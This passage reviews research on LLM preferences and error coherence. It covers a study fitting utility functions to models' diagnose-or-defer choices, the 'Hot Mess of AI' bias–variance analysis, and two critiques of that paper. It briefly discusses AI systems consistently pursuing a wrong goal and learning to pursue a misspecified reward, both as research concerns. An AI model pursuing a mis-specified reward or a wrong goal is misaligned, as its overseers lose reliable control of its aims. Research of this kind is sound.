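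These experiments mostly measure which outcome or task a model prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models combine preferences with probabilities. Each model estimated the probability that a patient was ill and separately chose to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers then looked for the penalties for each kind of error, and for deferring, that best explained the choices. For example, if the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, a model that gives illness a 30% chance should defer, because the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing illness and 1.2 for ruling it out.

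The four models' choices matched the best-fitting costs in 61–82% of cases, and in 85–100% when the researchers included the model's own probability estimate in the question. High consistency can be uninformative, because a model that always defers fits perfectly if deferring has zero cost. Some of the models almost always deferred at first. The models also described their own costs poorly, and instructing them to use particular costs only partly worked.

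Unlike an ideal agent, these models do not keep their beliefs separate from their utilities. When Yamin and colleagues gave them the correct probabilities, the models also acted as if the penalty for deferring had increased. A utility function fitted to answers to one version of a question may therefore fail to predict answers to another.

### Whether errors point towards a goal

An AI could also fail without consistently pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

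error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide AI models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, while variance measures how much the answers differ between attempts. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", and found that it rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, for example, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

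*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* disputes this conclusion, objecting that the paper's technical definition of incoherence differs from the ordinary meaning. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, while a larger one has 0.002 and 0.008. Both values are lower for the larger model, yet its error-incoherence is 80%, compared with 10% for the small one. In the post's discussion, the "Hot Mess" researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence. They still expect measured trends to predict the behaviour of advanced AI better than thought experiments do.

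*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments are inconclusive. One problem is that models reason for longer on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions could explain the main result. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had more variable errors, although their accuracy was similar.

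The tasks Hägele and colleagues scored also had clear targets, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable AI may learn to pursue it more reliably. The researchers share this worry, and expect bias to dominate as AIs become more capable if the reward is badly specified.
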